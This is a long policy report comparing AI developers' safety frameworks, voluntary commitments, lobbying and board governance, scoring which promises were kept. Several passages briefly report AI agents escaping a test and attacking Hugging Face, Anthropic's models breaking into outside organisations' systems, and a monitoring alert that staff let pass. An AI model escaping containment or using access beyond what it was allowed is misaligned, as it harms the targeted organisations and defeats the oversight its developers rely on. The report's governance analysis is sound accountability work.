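The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, set two thresholds for AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can do research better than people can, or if, for several months running, it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt development at the "Critical" level until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

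This is one of the most precise promises in any framework, since it includes a number, a baseline year and a consequence. But it applies only at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. By the time OpenAI had to stop, its models would already have been speeding up its research for a long time.

OpenAI's commitment also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The duty to announce the adjustment is valuable because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI loosens its requirements. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the other conditions, and staying safer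 than the least careful competitor is a low minimum.

One of the "critical capability levels" in Google DeepMind's framework concerns AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The framework gives no figure comparable to OpenAI's fivefold one, so the company would have to decide what "substantially" means. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later and received far more criticism because, unlike Google DeepMind, it had previously made a commitment that didn't depend on other developers.

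Meta's framework, also from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe Meta couldn't prevent by other means. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise no longer applies if a competitor's model could do the same damage, so it restricts Meta less as other companies build dangerous models.

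xAI gave figures that outsiders can test. Its framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for dangerous information, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can run MASK. But a model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass, so a promise can be perfectly clear and still protect nobody.

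Safe Superintelligence's main promise was to sell nothing until its one safe product was ready. Outsiders could easily have told if the company broke it, but Sutskever loosened it in an interview by saying "Maybe".

| Promise | Precise enough to be broken? | Can an outsider tell? | Does it hold whatever rivals do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Partly; the highest levels were undefined | Partly, from published reports | Mostly, with exceptions for reckless rivals |
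| Anthropic, from February 2026 | The dated goals are, the "strong arguments" are not | More than before, but much evidence is secret | Its own plans do, its promises to delay do not |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, at a fivefold speed-up | Only if OpenAI publishes its figures | No, but it must announce a change |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hardly | Hardly | No, because of "uniquely" |
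| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, but the limits are lax | Yes, for public tests | The numerical limits don't mention rivals |

Each company can change its own framework without outside permission. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also avoid a violation by changing the framework first.

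### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise unlike any of these. If a careful rival that shared OpenAI's values came close to human-level AI, the company would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but it suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

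Competition weakens the other companies' promises, but this one takes effect only when a competitor is winning, so it is the only one designed to end a race. If several developers had sincerely made the same promise, the leader would have had less reason to hurry.

Nobody can measure the odds in the clause, though the odds and the deadline make it look precise. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival shared its values. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it over safety concerns and it now expects AI to help double the pace at which its models improve. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't close enough or careful enough, or that OpenAI is just as close. An outsider couldn't prove any of these replies wrong.

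The promise also became harder to keep as the time to keep it approached. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with few products and would have given up little by joining another project. It has since raised billions of dollars from investors who expect it to win customers from the companies it might have to help. A reader can test any promise about the distant future by asking what the company would have to give up to keep it when it falls due.

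### Was a promise that gave way worth making?

Anthropic argues that its pledge did a lot of good. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet its own ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. Although Anthropic has withdrawn the pledge, the filters still work and the laws are still in force.

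The strongest point against the pledge is that people trusted it. Some took jobs at Anthropic, or advised others to, because they believed the company would stop when its safeguards fell behind. Others may have thought regulation less urgent for the same reason. The pledge worked while it was easy to keep, but people needed it most for the time when keeping it would be hard. It was also the part of the policy that a competitive company was least likely to keep.

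How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's pledge probably didn't prevent a strong federal law, since Washington showed little interest in passing one. It probably had a larger effect on recruitment, because the promise to pause was one of the best-known practices that drew people to the company. If those recruits did useful safety work, the world gained from the broken promise, though the recruits could still fairly complain that they had joined on false terms.

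A conditional promise would have misled fewer people. If Anthropic had prominently said in 2023 that it would pause only as long as its rivals took similar care, it would have won less praise but had less to retract in 2026. Governments could also have found such a promise more useful, because they would have known what they had to arrange before the company would pause.

Another remedy is to make promises slower to weaken than to strengthen. Anthropic's rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company published it. If Anthropic had been required to give six months' public notice, the old pledge would have stayed in force until 24 August. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems. The board would have had to decide whether to go ahead with the change knowing this, while staff and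 customers watched.

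## Comparing what companies promised with what they did

Anthropic's pause pledge is the best-known promise that a frontier developer has withdrawn, but companies have made dozens of other promises to governments, employees and the public since 2023. Researchers have tried to score how well the companies keep them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included attacking their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) and publishing what the models can and can't do. The companies also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI did not sign.

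Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest.

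The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. OpenAI's score breaks down like this:

| Commitment | Indicators met | What the researchers found no proof of |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect threats from insiders |
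| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Reports on the model's limitations and appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | |

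Every indicator counts equally, so a programme to catch spies among the staff is worth as much as a programme to educate the public.

A company scored zero when the researchers found no public proof that it had kept a commitment, so it may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. The average score for that commitment was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, because one table gives full marks to Palantir, a data company that the text lists among the zeros.) Companies can clearly disclose something about their defences, since Anthropic described an insider-threat programme and OpenAI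 and Microsoft described how they limit access.

The method can also overstate how well a company did. Fourteen signatories got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce any. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety charities, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research in the same year that it broke up its team for controlling superintelligence.

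The study is therefore better evidence of what companies can document than of how safe they are. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. These companies have probably done more, but most also have large policy departments that document their work.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

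The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, and five companies also answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas covering 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as zero.

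| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Preventing existential disaster | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

Small differences in grades mean little. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, while its table gives the same score a C. The institute also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, and two of its 37 indicators reward companies for endorsing its statement on the subject and for answering its questionnaire. This was the first time since the index began that xAI didn't answer the questionnaire.

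Still, like Wang and colleagues, the experts put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top, using a different method and evidence from about a year and a half later. Publishing raises a company's rating under both methods, so part of that agreement may reflect which companies publish most.

The index also shows how little a grade can reveal about what happens inside a company. The experts judged OpenAI the strongest developer at assessing risk, and a few weeks later its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. But the experts had faulted OpenAI for finishing some of its outside testing only after its own staff had been using a model widely. OpenAI got full marks for information sharing in the White House study, but it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

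### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company also agreed to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the intolerable level. Four more companies have since joined, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was still gaining signatories three days before the Paris summit opened.

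The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the results a week after that summit. It announced in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had failed to keep every part of the promise.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The other six, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published none. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026.

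All the large American developers kept the easy half of the promise, though some were late or published only a draft. They have done worse on the other half, which was not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. As Freshfields summarises it, this half made no exception for reckless rivals. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause even if competitors did not. They can still claim to be keeping the Seoul promise, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

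### OpenAI's 20 per cent and Anthropic's 6 per cent

When OpenAI set up Sutskever and Leike's team on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, it promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, over the next four years.

In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he gave no figures.

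The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. If its total computing power doubled every year, the same chips would be 10 per cent of the total after one year, 5 per cent after two and 2.5 per cent after three. OpenAI could also have left most of the work until the end of the four years, in July 2027. So even someone with access to its records would have struggled to prove in May 2024 that it had broken the pledge, though breaking up the team was much clearer evidence that it had.

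In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities work.

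The two percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's was a share of all its computing power, including what it used to serve customers, while Anthropic's was a share of the computing power it used for research. If research took half of Anthropic's computing power, that 6 per cent would be 3 per cent of its total. Anthropic's figure also covers one week and depends on the company's own definition of safety work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor numbers like these.

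Despite these problems, Anthropic's figure is more useful than OpenAI's pledge, because the company plans to keep publishing it, so readers will be able to see whether it falls. The figure is also low for a company that was founded to make AI safe. Even if the true share were twice as high, nearly nine-tenths of the research computing would go to other things.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

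The White House signatories promised to publish a safety report with every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and published a short first report about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that the report would come with the full release, but the public was already using the model. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

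OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had more capable models on sale. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the delay. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but nobody outside could check this without a report. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a final version of its safety framework, which it published on the same day as the report.

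xAI has done better with a smaller promise. After someone changed Grok's instructions without permission in early 2025 and the chatbot made racially charged statements, the company published those instructions and promised to keep them up to date. Google, OpenAI and Meta don't publish theirs. By June 2026, however, xAI had not updated the public copy since December, according to the Future of Life Institute.

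In each case the company was in a hurry to release a model, and writing the report first would have delayed the release. The reports came out weeks late, and public complaints probably shortened some of the delays. Outsiders can easily notice a missing report, so companies would find it hard to abandon this kind of promise quietly.

### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's refusal

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

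Google deleted the promise in February 2025. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence work. Google had kept its promise for almost seven years and given up at least one large contract for it, but dropped it once its rivals were taking such work.

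The Future of Life Institute describes the same change across the industry between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also relaxed earlier bans on military use, while xAI offered its models to armed forces "without ideological constraints".

When Anthropic took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, it kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and allow every lawful use. Amodei refused, and the Trump administration banned the company from Pentagon work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar protections.

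This is the clearest case of a developer keeping a promise under pressure. The government had publicly threatened Anthropic, and the company couldn't have known how much refusing would hurt it. Amodei later wrote that refusing could have seriously damaged the company's future. But Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion nine months later, so the refusal did it little lasting harm.

The limits are narrow, though. When journalists asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He added that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic can refuse a contract, but it can't see everything a customer does with the model, and its promise doesn't cover software that helps a person choose targets.

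### Giving up sales and speed

Anthropic had its first Mythos model in February 2026 but did not offer a model of that class to the general public until June. The model was unusually good at hacking. It found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In April Anthropic gave it to leading cybersecurity companies so they could start fixing the flaws, as Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI #16* on thezvi. The public version, Fable 5, came with strict filters on biology and hacking.

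Amodei believes Anthropic lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, also argues that the company hurt itself financially, because customers complained constantly about the filters. Within days of Fable 5's release, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security, and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Anthropic's loud warnings about the model's abilities may have contributed to the order.

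The benefit is harder to measure. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It doesn't say how many of those flaws the delay gave people time to fix before attackers found them.

While customers waited for the new model, Anthropic's own staff could use it in their research. The delay therefore reduced the danger of misuse but did nothing to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the delay, so it is better evidence of the company's judgement than of its willingness to follow binding rules.

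That August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and tightened security in its research systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI also said that new safety monitoring would add about 20 per cent to its computing costs. If that figure is right, OpenAI was now spending a large amount on monitoring its models, though monitoring is different from the alignment research it promised in 2023.

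OpenAI had strong reasons to act. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to the escaped model. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but the company saw no need to pause in August. It announced its own training delay three months later.

### Supporting regulation in public and lobbying against it

Altman urged American senators in May 2023 to require licences and outside audits for powerful AI. That year OpenAI lobbied European officials not to apply the AI Act's strictest rules to general models such as GPT-4. In 2024 it opposed a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside evaluations and incident reports. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

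The Future of Life Institute, which collected this record, also lists the political spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who co-founded Leading the Future. The group has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says that it doesn't fund such groups itself. It prefers national rules, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation without making anyone safer. Its position has moved, and it endorsed an Illinois safety bill in 2026, but for three years it supported regulation in general while opposing most of the specific rules that legislators proposed.

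Google's lobbying is harder to see. Legg has said that AI can and should be regulated, but Google opposed SB 1047, and trade associations representing it fought later bills in California, New York and Illinois. Meta opposed much the same laws, but that fits what Zuckerberg says in public, so it broke no promise by doing so. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report Mowshowitz quoted on thezvi.

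Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company angered White House officials in May 2025 by lobbying against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. A week later Amodei called a ten-year ban on state laws "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The company also endorsed California's 2025 safety law and gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules. Its record on SB 1047 was more mixed. It objected to key parts of the bill, helped to rewrite it, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

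In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe its main terms:

- Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents.
- Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
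- The government could block a model only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
- Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend a model.
- The law would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the dispute is about whether this bill was strong enough. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz thought it clearly wasn't. He compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and found that Anthropic's version overrode more state law and gave the government weaker enforcement powers. He also complained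 that even the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the damage threshold.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought its rules on evaluators' access were an improvement. He also suggested an innocent reason for the weak blocking power, since an administration could misuse a stronger one against a company it disliked. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon work in February and suspended its models in June, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved, though a judge's involvement also suits its commercial interests.

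Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft turned the company's June proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law, and pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. It would also require a report whenever a model broke out and reached outside systems, which would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He promised to revise the parts on state law. Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but asked why Anthropic would begin negotiations with a compromise.

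### Calvin and Amodei compare lists

Later in October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied at length with a list of his own. Mowshowitz summarised both lists on thezvi. Items in the same row below don't correspond to each other.

| Calvin's list | Amodei's list |
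|---|---|
| Starting a team to design its own chips | Helping to pass California's safety law and others |
| Agreeing to buy $500 billion of computing power | Filtering biology requests so strictly that scientists complain |
| Letting Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development work | Delaying the general release of Mythos |
| Spending heavily on automating research | Calling for a government power to block models |
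| Dropping the promise to pause alone | Refusing the Pentagon's terms |
| Writing a second, weaker compliance policy with no binding rules on internal use | Supporting limits on chip sales to China |
| Telling Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a configuration mistake | Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control |
| Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" | Publishing long reports on its models' risks |
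| Circulating the draft bill | Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Amodei described the first four items on Calvin's list as ordinary business from before his September call for pacing. He defended the two policy changes by saying the company needed flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better, and the company had already backed away from its letter to Congress. He mainly argued that the sacrifices on his own list far outweighed the mistakes on Calvin's. Mowshowitz agreed that those sacrifices were expensive, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

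Both lists can be accurate because they cover different things. The sacrifices on Amodei's list lost Anthropic revenue or political support. Most were restrictions on who can use its models and for what, or support for rules that would apply to everyone. None slowed Anthropic's work on its next model, which is mostly what Calvin's list is about. Readers who worry mainly about misuse will find Amodei's list more impressive, while those who worry about recursive self-improvement will find Calvin's more alarming. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced the following month was the first act that clearly counted in its favor for both kinds of reader.

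Only a few of the 18 items involve promises. Anthropic kept a promise by refusing the Pentagon, but it dropped its pause pledge. Nearly all the other items are things it chose to do without having promised them.

### What the kept promises have in common

| Promise | What keeping it would cost | Could outsiders see? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | Yes | Most large developers did, some late |
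| Publish a report with each major model | Days or weeks before a launch | Yes | Google and xAI were late, and OpenAI exempted one model |
| No AI for weapons (Google) | Defence contracts | Partly | Google kept it for almost seven years, then deleted it |
| Limits on military use (Anthropic) | A contract and the government's goodwill | Partly | Anthropic kept it under threat |
| 20 per cent of computing power for alignment (OpenAI) | Chips that other teams wanted | No | Staff said that OpenAI never came close |
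| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Its place in the race | Partly | Anthropic dropped it before the test came |

Companies have been more willing to give up money than their position in the AI race. Anthropic turned down a contract and Google withdrew from a larger one, but OpenAI did not provide the chips it had promised, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop even if its competitors did not. A lost contract is a one-time cost of known size, but a company that falls behind fears it may never catch up.

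It also matters whether outsiders can see a company break its promise. If Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, its staff and customers would have known within a day. But nobody outside OpenAI could see how many chips the alignment team had, and the public learned about the shortage only after people resigned. Vague promises are the easiest to drop. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing, and few people noticed until a scholar of nonprofits spotted the change, as Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains.

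The pauses of August and November 2026 don't fit this pattern, since both companies slowed down. But neither had promised to pause. Each chose when to begin and how long to wait, after agents had attacked real organisations and while governments were watching. This suggests that a public incident can lead a company to slow down when an earlier promise did not, though two cases are too few to be sure.

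The record is also skewed, because journalists seldom report that a company has quietly kept a promise, while companies advertise their own sacrifices. Someone relying on a particular promise should therefore look past the company's general reputation and ask what resources keeping it would take, and who outside the company would notice within a month if it stopped. By that standard, a promise about computing power is worth little unless the company regularly publishes the figure and lets someone else check it.

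## Finding out who inside a company can stop it

A company keeps an expensive safety promise only if someone inside it has the power to insist. When a monitoring tool raised the alarm at OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. Cancelling a release or a training run is usually up to the chief executive, who answers to a board of directors. Boards seldom approve individual training runs. Their main power is to hire and dismiss the chief executive, so anyone who wants to know whether a company can stop against its chief executive's wishes has to find out who controls the board:

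1. Who appoints the directors?
2. Whose interests must they serve by law?
3. Who can remove them?
4. What do managers tell them?
5. Who can change these rules?

Much of the information about who inside a company can stop it is in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and anyone can request their certificates from the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* discusses documents obtained this way. A company that sells shares to the public also has to describe its board in a prospectus. But agreements with large investors are often private, and they can take away powers that the certificate seems to grant.

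### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

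The law doesn't say how much weight a board should give each consideration. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that a board could give profit a third of the weight, give it only a fifth, or put it first every time. If a shareholder challenges the decision, a court will uphold it as long as the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and made a choice that some sensible person could approve.

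Members of the public can't sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Shareholders can, but in an unlisted company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

A public benefit corporation may therefore delay a dangerous model at its shareholders' expense, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) concedes that this legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public.

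A company can also give up benefit corporation status. xAI registered as one in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported it.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit directors choose their own successors. In 2019 the organisation needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for its investors. OpenAI capped those investors' profits and advised them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

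On paper, this gave the board more power over its company than any other frontier developer's independent directors have had. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Sutskever, used that power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors hadn't known about ChatGPT until after its release. They gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal, and they never fully explained it to the staff.

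Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues. When an executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". But on 20 November about 700 of the 770 employees, many of whom held valuable stakes in OpenAI, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too. Two days later Altman was chief executive again, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

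Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. A year later Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. In both cases, the directors harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. At OpenAI, Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers eventually left.

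The comparison rests on only two cases and assumes that OpenAI's directors acted out of concern for safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

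OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. To judge any board's power, a reader should therefore ask whether, in the week after the board used it, the staff would stay, whether they would lose money by supporting the board, and whether a rival could hire them all at once. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

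### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removing the cap on profits. The nonprofit would have held a large stake but lost control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding depend on removing the cap. But OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

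The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general set several conditions for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money.
- Most of the directors must be independent of management.
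- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

These powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's outside guardians. But at first, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said the new directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doubted they would do anything drastic soon. He and Reiter expect them to hesitate because rivals have caught up and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere.

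The committee's powers also leave gaps. The text mentions halting releases but not training, although a model can speed up AI research without being sold. The committee also can't act on a problem until it hears about it, and on-call staff handled the June 2026 alert. If the committee stopped the model that OpenAI decided not to release that September, that is evidence that the committee works, but if managers stopped it, they could decide differently next time.

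The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, though their offices are small and busy. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to relax the agreement to make its shares easier to sell. Still, the company's own plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, which survived mainly because of state officials.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued to enforce its original mission, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He wanted the court to remove both men and award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). He also asked it to undo the 2025 restructuring.

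On 18 May 2026, after a trial in Oakland, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that he had three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that a separate competition-law question was still undecided.

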